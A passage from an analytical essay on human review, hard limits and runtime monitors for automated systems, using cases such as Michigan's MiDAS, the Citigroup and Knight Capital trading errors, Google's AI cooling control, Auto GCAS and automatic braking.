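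Michael Santoro, who wrote that article, argues that last-minute approval is least reliable when the stakes are highest. In Santoro's example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers must decide whether the van in front of them is the right one. A model could use the same cues the soldiers might use, such as the van's movements, and if the situation is too new for a model, a tired soldier with seconds to decide may do no better. Santoro would have people set the balance between missed threats and civilian harm in advance, then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

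This is a good argument against relying on an operator who has no more information than the software, but it is weaker when the operator has more. A soldier may see children getting out of the van, for example, when the model has only last week's intelligence. It is also possible to decide the balance in advance and still give someone time to check whether a particular case fits it.

### Michigan removes the caseworker

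An agency can also give a system control by removing human review. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. MiDAS, which used fixed rules rather than machine learning, compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. For nearly two years, it could issue a formal finding of fraud based on a mismatch without a caseworker reviewing the case.

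One rule produced false mismatches by spreading a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and honestly claimed benefits for the other seven. Spread over 13 weeks, the earnings look like $500 a week, including the seven weeks without work. MiDAS would then treat the claimant as having hidden wages.

The system sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud. They then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value, so a claimant who had received $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. In effect, the agency had left the job of reviewing to the accused, who had a short period to object and might not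 know it had begun.

In an early review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, the agency found that 93% were wrong. A larger review in 2017 covered 62,784 findings of fraud. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong.

The difference suggests that caseworkers stopped some false accusations, but it doesn't show how many, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Caseworkers were still involved in almost 10,000 wrong findings, and a 44% error rate in fraud accusations would be indefensible even if a person had signed every one. The agency ended fully automatic findings in 2015. In 2022, after the state's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle the claims.

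MiDAS had direct control, so its authority is easy to recognise, but it is still a useful comparison for advisory systems. If a caseworker had approved every finding after looking at the same spread-out earnings for 20 seconds, the agency could have called MiDAS advisory and still accused nearly all the same people.

### A test for de facto control

A reviewer has to do several things to stop a wrong output. They need information that could reveal the error, they have to notice it, and they have to be willing to refuse. If d is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override because they have recognised the error, then

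d = i × m × r

Here i is the share of wrong outputs for which the reviewer has information that could expose the mistake, m is the share of those mistakes that the reviewer notices, and r is the share of noticed mistakes that the reviewer refuses to pass. Suppose the reviewer has the information for 90% of wrong outputs and notices 80% of those mistakes, but refuses to pass only 10% of the ones they notice because refusals reduce their bonus. They stop 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 7.2% of wrong outputs. Training the reviewer to notice every mistake they have the information to catch would raise this only to 9%. If the employer instead stopped reducing the bonus for refusals and r rose to 90%, the reviewer would stop about 65%.

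This suggests four things to measure in any system whose output is formally advice:

1. **How often reviewers override wrong outputs.** This is d, and an auditor can estimate it by planting errors or by going back to cases that later turned out to be wrong. The overall override rate is no substitute.
2. **Minutes per case.** The time a reviewer actually spends should be compared with the time a proper check takes. Laboratory studies of automation bias show that people can miss errors even when the evidence is in front of them, so enough time is necessary but not sufficient.
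3. **Independent information.** The reviewer needs facts that the system did not supply or use, and those facts have to bear on the mistake it is likely to make.
4. **The cost of disagreeing.** This includes targets, discipline and lost pay, but also extra forms, a supervisor's signature or a long telephone call.

The first measure shows whether reviewers have any effect, and the others help to explain why. If nobody can measure the first, a bad result on any of the others is enough for suspicion, because a low value of i, m or r makes d low whatever the other two are. There is no natural cut-off, but a regulator might reasonably say that a system has de facto control if reviewers stop fewer than one in ten of its wrong outputs, and ask for a much higher rate where the harm is irreversible.

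nH Predict and Lavender make good trial cases because both are formally advisory and both have drawn accusations that the advice decides the result.

| Measure | nH Predict | Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | Unknown; appeals over admissions do not measure it | Unknown; the reported 90% accuracy describes the system, not its reviewers |
| Time per case | Not public | About 20 seconds, according to one officer |
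| Independent information | Staff can consult clinical records from the facility | Reportedly little beyond the target's sex; the army says analysts examine each target independently |
| Cost of disagreeing | Reported 1% target and threat of dismissal; UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide | Little public evidence of formal penalties |

If the officers' account is right, Lavender effectively controlled the decisions. Twenty seconds is too short to assess whether someone is a militant, and the one fact the officer checked could not reveal the most likely kind of error. If the army's account is right, analysts examined targets independently, so humans still made the decisions. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and of how many they rejected after finding contrary evidence, would be better evidence of who had control than a written policy requiring them to check.

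Coordinators and physicians at naviHealth, by contrast, appear to have the information they need to recognise a bad estimate, so the main question is whether they could act on it without being penalised. The evidence that they had to meet a strict target is serious, but it comes from journalism, and the court has not yet ruled on it. The strongest evidence that the tool controlled decisions in practice would be records of stays in which staff noted that a patient needed more time but coverage still ended close to the predicted date. If the records instead show that staff often extended such stays without being penalised, UnitedHealth's description of the tool as a guide would be much more convincing.

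TCAS would also meet the test, since pilots have seconds to respond and are required to obey it. It should, because a finding of de facto control identifies who decides and does not imply that the decisions are bad. A regulator should therefore examine a system that meets the test as if it were wired to the actuator. The EU's highest court in effect did this in its SCHUFA ruling, when it treated a credit score as a decision. TCAS can pass that examination because aviation authorities tested and standardised it on the assumption that crews would obey it. An insurer or an army that calls its software advisory may never have tested it to that standard.

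## Approval steps and hard limits in trading and industrial cooling

A regulator who treats an advisory system as if it controlled the actuator also needs to know what could stop a bad output before it reaches the actuator. A gate may be a person who confirms each action, a warning that the person can dismiss, or a limit that separate machinery enforces. Investment banks often apply all three to a single order. Regulators have described two trading accidents in enough detail to show which gates held. Both involved conventional software without machine learning.

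### A mistyped order at Citigroup

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million. The order system had one field for the value of a basket (a set of shares traded together) and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a unit was worth about $7,700, so the software built a $444 billion order to sell 349 stocks.

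The trader checked the basket's value before continuing, but looked at a field that depended on an outside price feed, which was down. Without a price, the software multiplied the number of units by −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for the sale. Other fields displayed the correct value.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft blocks, and that a trader can override only the soft ones. One button cancelled the whole basket, and the other overrode all the soft blocks at once. The trader pressed the second without reading the list, then pressed "OK" on a last box that gave the value of what remained, about $196 billion.

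| Check | What it stopped |
|---|---|
| Value field that the trader looked at | Nothing |
| 646 soft blocks | Nothing |
| Hard blocks on single stocks | 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation by the trader | Nothing |
| Rejection because of missing data or closed markets | 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Automatic suspension once trading had begun | 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Two monitoring teams | Nothing |
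| The trader, on noticing the mistake | Everything still unsold |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended, in just under 14 minutes. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid the two regulators £61.6 million in fines.

### Why the blocks held and the warnings didn't

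The trader confirmed the total in the final box even though it was more than 3,000 times too large. The intensive-care doctors who stopped most of the extreme doses had to judge each one, whereas Citigroup's software let the trader answer 646 questions with one click. The PRA concluded that the warnings had limited value as a control because traders could easily click through them.

The checks also weren't independent of each other. The trader who confirmed the order was the person who had mistyped it, so the confirmation added little independent review. One soft block was supposed to warn about the basket's total value, but it relied on the same missing price feed as the field the trader had looked at. It displayed the message "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "wave notional" means the total value of the basket. Under the rules for fuel-storage sites, engineers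 could not have counted these checks as independent layers of protection. A safer program would have rejected any basket it could not price.

The hard blocks worked whether or not the trader read them, but Citigroup had set them badly. They limited each stock to $2 billion and 200 million shares but didn't limit the total. A basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without any order exceeding the dollar limit. MCAS also limited each action but not the total. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, and the FCA found that a similar limit in London would have cancelled the entire order.

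Citigroup added one within two weeks, at $4 billion, and cut the limit on each stock to $250 million. It also extended an existing hard block to this type of trading, stopping any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume. The FCA found that this block alone would have stopped every order in the mistyped basket. A limit based on volume is more informative than a fixed sum because a $100 million sale barely affects a very large company's share price but could overwhelm the market for a small company's shares.

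The new basket limit is still 69 times the sale the trader intended. It has to be high because the desk sometimes has good reasons to trade very large baskets. A trader who typed $580 million instead of $58 million would stay well below the limit and might get past the other hard blocks too. Catching such an error still depends on warnings and people, so Citigroup needs warnings that traders will read as well as limits they can't override.

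Citigroup's trading program limited the harm partly by accident. It split each order into small pieces and scheduled them over the rest of the day, which traders do to get a good average price, and this slowed the harm enough for other controls to act. Four of these controls suspended orders automatically, but one had become weak. It stopped trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived, and Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020. Nobody reviewed the threshold for the next two years, and on the day of the error the control suspended only eight orders.

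The staff monitoring the trades did not help catch the error. One desk, which was covering for absent colleagues, received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not escalate them. While European shares fell, its staff phoned other desks and read newswires to find out why. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the mistake by looking at a risk report that was separate from the faulty order screen. The report showed a large and growing bet against European shares, where the trader expected the opposite.

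### Knight Capital and the limit that stopped nothing

At Knight Capital, a large American broker, a router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without anyone having to approve them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The function originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function.

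In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and activated the old function. The function had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.

In the roughly 45 minutes the fault lasted, Knight made 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and had sold $3.15 billion of other stocks that it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

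Knight's controls against erroneous orders checked orders before they reached the router. The 212 customer orders were valid, and the fault arose after they had passed the check. Even a simple comparison of the number of orders entering and leaving the router would have shown that 212 had become millions. A hospital would make the same mistake if it checked the rate a nurse typed but not the rate at which the pump ran. A limit can catch every fault in a system only if it sits between the system and the actuator and nothing after it can change the action.

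The account where Knight's unwanted shares accumulated also had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Instead, somebody was supposed to remember the limit. The monitoring screen did not display it, raised no automatic alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

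People could have disconnected the router at any time. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account as soon as trading began. Knight had no procedure for when to cut a faulty system off from the market, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began running the old function too.

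### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers that can send orders to an exchange or that let customers trade under the broker's identity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) sets out the main duties:

- **Total exposure.** The broker's controls must reject orders that would exceed credit or capital limits set in advance, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole.
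- **Erroneous orders.** They must also reject orders that are too large, have an unreasonable price, or look like duplicates. The broker must check single orders or orders over a short period.
- **Control.** The financial controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer with a fast trading program can't loosen them.
- **Review.** The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

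Other provisions deal with legal compliance, such as blocking people who are not allowed to trade. The financial provisions come close to requiring a hard limit, but they set no standard for the quality of the trading program. A broker must meet the same requirements whether the order comes from a person, a short script or a learned model.

The rule had applied to Knight for about a year before the accident. It requires limits to be "appropriate" but gives no figures, and it leaves each firm to find the gaps in its own controls. Knight's reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading, and it responded with measures against that particular error. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated only that Knight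 had "processes" to comply, a drafting mistake he did not notice. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### From recommendations to direct control in Google's data centres

Google changed the authority of a machine-learning system in the opposite direction and published its reasons. The system chooses settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers that cool Google's servers. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) describe an early version that gave recommendations. One group of neural networks, trained on past sensor data, predicted how efficiently a data centre would use energy. Two more groups predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could rule out recommendations likely to break operating limits. In tests at a live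 data centre, the system consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

Operators learned from these recommendations, for example, that it was better to spread the cooling load over more machines. But they said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that Google built in response.

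Every five minutes, the new system collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies its safety constraints and sends it to the data centre, where a local control system checks the settings against its own constraints before applying them. An operator who had to approve each cycle would face 288 decisions a day.

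Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

1. Continuous monitoring checks that the AI does not violate the safety constraints.
2. If it does, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
3. The transfer is smooth, so the equipment does not suffer a sudden change.
4. Two layers of verification check each action, one in the cloud against a list that the operators wrote and one on site.
5. The cloud system and the physical plant stay in constant communication.
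6. The AI estimates its own uncertainty and discards actions in which it has low confidence.
7. Conventional rules can run the plant if the AI has to stop.
8. A human can override the AI at any time.

The uncertainty estimate comes from the AI, so it can fail together with the AI's choice of action. The on-site check is much closer to a hard limit, because a separate control system enforces it. Google calls the arrangement direct control, but it is also gated execution, because Google replaced a human reviewer with a program that can check every action in every cycle.

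Gamble and Gao write that they kept the new version within a narrower range of operating conditions than they might have, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability. The savings rose from 12% when direct control began to about 30% after nine months. The difference between 40% and 30% does not measure the savings lost to the narrower range, because the 40% comes from tests at one site and the 30% is an average from routine operation, measured against past performance.

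Google planned to widen the boundaries as the technology matured. This is sensible if tests show that the wider range is safe, but a year of good results inside the old range is weak evidence about conditions outside it. Each change to the boundaries may also change the worst case, even with the same software.

### What the Trane trials could guarantee

DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment and building controls, to try a similar system in other companies' buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports two three-month trials, one at a university and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's existing rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared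 only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. Cooling used about 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other.

Luo and colleagues call the AI's outputs "recommendations", although the building's control system could carry them out without human approval. The control system ran its own safety checks and could modify an action before passing it to the equipment.

The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions in the plant. An action constraint might set the lowest water temperature the AI can request, which software can enforce by never sending a lower number. A constraint on conditions might require the water leaving the plant to stay below a certain temperature for the next hour. Checking the requested number can't guarantee this, because the result also depends on the weather, the equipment and how many people are in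 the building.

For these, the AI relied on prediction. In each cycle it generated 100,000 permitted actions, and several neural networks predicted the consequences of each. It discarded an action unless

μ + α × σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction for the quantity in question, σ is how much the networks disagree, α sets the safety margin, and u is the limit. Suppose the limit is 7.5°C, the average prediction is 7.0°C, σ is 0.3 and α is 2. The result is 7.6°C, so the AI rejects the action even though it expects the water to stay below the limit.

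The margin helps when the networks disagree because they have too little data. It offers less protection when they all make the same wrong prediction, which may well happen because they learn from the same data. Luo and colleagues found a related problem in networks trained on the old controller's records. The controller had nearly always used the same settings, so the networks often ignored them and predicted everything from the weather and the state of the plant. Such a network can score well on past data but be useless for judging a new action. The researchers found the fault by changing a setting and checking whether the predictions changed as engineers expected.

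Building managers also struggled to write the constraints. They could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but had trouble listing every unacceptable one in advance. Some of their limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old controller broke them too. Over the trial, the AI met the constraints on conditions about as often as the old controller did, which is reassuring but not a guarantee.

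This experience shows that limits are not always easy to set for narrow systems. The AI had only 12 settings to choose, so the engineers could list everything it could do, but they had much more trouble listing everything that could go wrong as a result. They handled one difficult case, the order in which the chillers took turns, by not letting the AI control it. That order affected wear over several weeks, far longer than the effects of the other settings lasted.

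Newer deployments have reported savings in the same range or higher. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14% to 21% from a 2025 deployment in a working data centre, where the AI had learned from existing records rather than by experimenting on the plant. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. It also describes a comparison of two ways to prevent overheating. One penalises the AI during training for letting temperatures rise too far. The other has the AI imitate an existing controller first, then corrects its unsafe actions before they take effect. The second method led to far fewer violations and still saved substantial power.

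### A general method: runtime assurance

Engineers have a general method for giving a controller authority without having to prove that it is safe. They call it runtime assurance, and one common version is the Simplex architecture. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the parts, which map fairly well onto Google's cooling system:

| Part | What it does | In Google's cooling system |
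|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Does the job well, but nobody has verified that it is safe | Neural networks in the cloud |
| Backup controller | Does a simpler job that engineers can verify | Conventional rules on site |
| Monitor | Checks the state of the plant and the proposed action | Continuous monitoring and the on-site check |
| Switching rule | Decides which controller's output reaches the actuator | Automatic transfer after a violation, or an operator's decision |

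The method works with any primary controller, including a neural network or a person. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and usually the backup, and they don't have to repeat the work when somebody retrains the network. This suits machine learning, where the primary controller may be too complicated to verify and may change every night. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the method should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

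The main difficulty is deciding when to switch to the backup. A car heading for a wall breaks no rule until it hits the wall, but by then the backup can't help. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour is still in what engineers call the constraint set, which contains every state that does not break a rule now. But it is no longer in the safe set, the part of the constraint set from which the backup can keep the system within the rules forever.

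For a car that brakes at a constant rate b, the distance it needs to stop from speed v is v²/2b. A state with distance d to the wall is therefore in the safe set if

d ≥ v²/2b

A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 7.5 metres per second every second, needs 900/15 = 60 metres to stop.

A monitor that checks the car only ten times a second would act too late if it waited until the wall was 60 metres away. It has to calculate where the car will be after the proposed action. Suppose the primary controller requests an acceleration of 3 metres per second per second when the wall is 64 metres away. A tenth of a second later, the car would be travelling at 30.3 metres per second with 61.0 metres left, but it would need 61.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore blocks the action, and the backup controller applies the brakes. If the wall were 65 metres away, the car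 would have 62.0 metres left after the same action, so the monitor would allow it.

In general, let S be the safe set, x the current state, and F(x, u) the state that action u leads to by the next check. The rule is:

- if F(x, u) is in S, carry out u;
- otherwise, carry out the backup's action.

The backup takes over in time if the system starts in S and the monitor applies this rule at every step. An action that passes the check leaves the system in S. If an action fails, the system is still in S when the backup takes over, and by definition the backup can keep it there. This holds whatever the primary controller proposes, so it doesn't depend on that controller's error rate.

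Google's description differs from this in that control passes to a neutral state if the AI violates a constraint. Switching after a violation is safe only if the engineers set the constraint far enough short of the real danger zone that the backup has time to recover. Hobbs and colleagues call this margin a buffer. The right size depends on how fast conditions can deteriorate and how strongly the backup can act.

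Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance or have the computer simulate the backup before each action. Calculating it in advance makes each check fast, but for complicated systems the calculated set is usually much smaller than the true one, so the monitor intervenes when it doesn't need to. Simulation can allow more freedom, but it needs more computing power and an accurate model. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the same trade-off in current research and concludes that the quality of a safe switching rule is limited by how well the states from which the backup can recover are described.

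The switching rule must also specify when the primary controller gets control back. If it returns as soon as the state is safe, it may cause the same problem again, and the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which can wear out equipment. Some designs keep the backup in charge until the system meets a further condition, such as passing an inspection by a person. Others avoid switching and make the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the system safe, so a car might accelerate a little less instead of braking hard.

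All of this assumes that a safe backup exists. A trading program has an easy one because it can stop sending orders. Stopping would have left Knight with some unwanted shares, but far fewer than it had after 45 minutes. The infusion pump has no such backup, because stopping it and holding the last rate can both harm the patient, so a monitor that raises false alarms would also do harm. Engineers can make lift door sensors very sensitive because reopening the doors unnecessarily only wastes a few seconds, but a hospital can't do the same with the pump's monitor.

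### Where runtime assurance fails

The proof that the monitor will switch controllers in time assumes that its sensors report the current state correctly. If a sensor reports that the wall is 100 metres away when it is 50, the monitor will approve an action that makes a crash unavoidable. If the primary controller uses the same sensors, the error will probably affect both. The missing price feed at Citigroup similarly left both a trader and a warning relying on wrong information.

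Some sensor faults are easy to detect. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that signals keep arriving and that their values are reasonable, and stopping the safety system from acting on data that fail these tests. Slow drift is harder to detect. In the Trane trials, readings from the thermometers on the chillers gradually diverged from those on the pipe the chillers fed, then jumped back when somebody recalibrated the thermometers. The AI learned to allow for some of this drift, but a fixed limit of 7.5°C doesn't adjust, so if the thermometer reads half a degree low, the real limit becomes 8°C.

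The proof also depends on F, the model of how the plant responds. If the road is wet and the brakes are only half as effective as in the model, the car needs 120 metres to stop from 30 metres a second, so the acceleration that the monitor approved at 65 metres leads to a collision. Engineers can protect against this by assuming the worst plausible conditions, but the monitor then restricts the primary controller all the time. With 65 metres of clear road, the highest permitted speed falls from about 31 metres a second to 22, even on a dry day.

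Models also go out of date. Chillers lose capacity over months or years as dirt and minerals build up inside them, and recover it as soon as somebody cleans them. A backup that engineers verified on a new chiller may not be able to cool the same building five years later. Verifying the software again won't reveal this, because the change is in the equipment.

The last kind of failure can happen even with perfect sensors and a perfect model. A monitor prevents only what its designers wrote down as a constraint, and some harms can't be seen in any single action. Most of the orders that Knight's router sent would have passed a check on order size. Citigroup's basket contained 291 orders that each passed the hard blocks and together came to $196 billion. In both cases the remedy is fairly simple, because the harm builds up in a total that a program can calculate. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers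 to limit that total for this reason.

Some totals span many brokers, so no single broker's monitor can track them. If fifty brokers use the same model and all sell at once, each may stay within its own limits while the market collapses. Only an exchange or a regulator sees enough of the trading to set a limit on the combined effect.

Some harms may have no running total that a system could limit. A model that decides loan applications could turn down creditworthy people from one neighbourhood more often than similar people from another. Each refusal might fall within the bank's rules, and no single refusal would reveal the pattern. An auditor could find it by comparing thousands of decisions, but only after the bank had made them.

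## Where direct control has proved safer than warnings

Hard limits and monitors make direct control safer, but a system that only gives advice might be safer still. The fourth premise of the argument for withholding control is that direct control adds harm that advice does not. The best tests of this premise are hazards for which people first had warnings and later had machines that act by themselves. Fighter pilots, drivers and people with diabetes have all been through this change.

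### Fighter aircraft that pull themselves up

About three-quarters of the pilots who die in F-16 crashes fly a working aircraft into the ground, often because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. Air Force Magazine reports that the US Air Force tried six warning systems on the F-16. According to Amy Burns, who managed the research programme that followed, the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and conscious pilots found the early warnings so annoying that they ignored them or switched them off.

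In 2014 the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes over the controls. Before take-off the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the system uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map and works out the highest ground ahead. It also continuously calculates the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began at that moment. The system does nothing while that path clears the ground. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and gives control back to the pilot.

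The system predicts a path instead of acting at a fixed height because the height needed to recover depends on the dive. An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres a second loses 100 metres of height every second. If rolling level takes one second and the pull-up follows an arc with a radius of 1,000 metres, the recovery uses roughly 234 metres. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it uses about 673 metres. A system that always acted at 300 metres would interrupt the first pilot early and act too late to prevent the second from crashing.

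The automatic ground collision avoidance system waits as long as it can because pilots often fly low on purpose. Test pilots who dived at the ground from many angles did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers therefore made the system act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, when a pilot who was still in command would already have pulled up. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) also requires the recovery to use the strongest manoeuvre the aircraft is allowed to make, since a gentler one would have to start sooner.

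The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) likewise puts avoiding unneeded warnings above recovering the aircraft. This is partly because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably make pilots do so. The requirements listed by Hobbs and colleagues also forbid a recovery during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem that Auto GCAS depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery at any time.

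Hobbs and Li (2023) report in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that the system had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s by November 2023. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives the same count in *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

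That 98% is a developer's estimate, and nobody has run a trial in which some pilots fly without the system. The individual rescues are still persuasive. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g and was less than four seconds from the ground when the jet levelled itself. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, could not tell at first whether the student had woken up in time, but the cockpit recording showed that the system had flown the recovery. A warning could not have saved the student, who was unconscious. Other air forces seem convinced too. In 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had ordered a system for its F-16s that takes over even if the pilot is unconscious.

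### Cars that brake for the driver

Drivers are usually awake, so a warning has a better chance of working in a car. Forward collision warning flashes, beeps or shakes the seat when the car is about to hit the one in front. Automatic emergency braking also applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

*Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018), a study for an American research institute funded by insurers, compared cars that had one of these options with cars of the same model and year that had neither. It counted how often each group ran into the back of another vehicle per year of insurance cover, adjusting for factors such as the driver's age and where the car was kept. A larger study, *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Aukema, Berman and colleagues), pooled data from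 eight carmakers and 13 states.

| Study | Fewer crashes, warning alone | Fewer crashes, warning and braking | Gain from adding braking to a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino's earlier study of several makes (2017) | 27% | 50% | 32% |
| Cicchino, General Motors cars (2018) | 17% | 43% | 31% |
| Aukema and colleagues | 16% | 49% | 39% |

The last column shows how much braking reduces the crashes that remain with a warning alone. For example, a drop from 84 crashes to 51 is a 39% reduction.

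Some of this gain probably comes from better sensors. In the General Motors cars, the warning-only system used a camera with a range of 60 metres and worked only above 40 kilometres an hour. The system with automatic braking had radar with a range of about 110 metres and worked at very low speeds. People who pay extra for automatic braking may also drive differently. And warnings have some effect even when they fail to prevent a crash. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* describes lorries that hit the vehicle in front but had first slowed by more than half, whether the system braked or only warned the driver.

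Other features show the same pattern, however. Cicchino cites a study in which parking sensors and a rear camera cut reversing crashes by 42%, and adding automatic brakes raised the reduction to 78%. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, found in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) that a warning that the car was leaving its lane had no significant effect on crashes in which a single vehicle ran off the road. Cars that also steered themselves back had 5.3% fewer of these crashes.

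Automatic braking has improved since the early studies. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* found that it reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in 2015–2017 cars and by 52% in 2021–2023 cars. PARTS found a 55.3% reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries, but gives no figure for warnings alone because so few new models have only a warning. PARTS also found that automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 8.5%, so authority over the brakes is of limited use when the car detects the hazard too late or not at all.

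### The cost of false braking

Automatic braking can also trigger when nothing is in the way, and the driver behind may not stop in time. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking with an empty road ahead. Six of the complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. The regulator widened the investigation to nearly 3 million vehicles in 2024. Complaints are a poor measure of how often this happens, because most drivers who experience it don't report it.

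The crash studies don't measure the effect of false braking either. Aukema and colleagues did not know how far each car had driven, so they used the number of cars hit from behind as a stand-in. For each group of cars, they divided the number that struck another vehicle by the number hit from behind. If false braking causes more cars to be hit from behind, this ratio falls and automatic braking looks better than it is.

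Suppose cars without the system strike 1,000 vehicles and are struck 1,000 times. Over the same distance, cars with it strike 560 vehicles but are struck 1,100 times, with the extra 100 crashes caused by false braking. The ratio of striking to struck falls from 1 to 0.51, so the study would report a 49% reduction in striking crashes when the true figure was 44%, and it would miss the 100 extra crashes.

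A later check makes a large error of this kind unlikely. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* describes an analysis that used each car's actual mileage and found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% using the usual method. If false braking had greatly inflated the older results, the mileage-based figure should have been lower.

### Insulin pumps that adjust the dose

People with type 1 diabetes take insulin to keep their blood sugar down. Too much insulin can cause a seizure, a coma or death within hours, and too little is also dangerous. Many people wear a pump and a glucose sensor that sounds an alarm when blood sugar is low. The pump may suggest a mealtime dose for the wearer to confirm. At night, though, the alarm has to wake someone who may already be too ill to respond.

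Bergenstal and colleagues (2013) tested the simplest form of automatic action in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. All 247 patients had a sensor and an insulin pump, and for about half of them the pump also stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell below a threshold. Over three months, patients with the automatic stop had 32% fewer episodes of low blood sugar at night than the others. None of them had a severe episode, while four of the others did. Average blood sugar was about the same in both groups.

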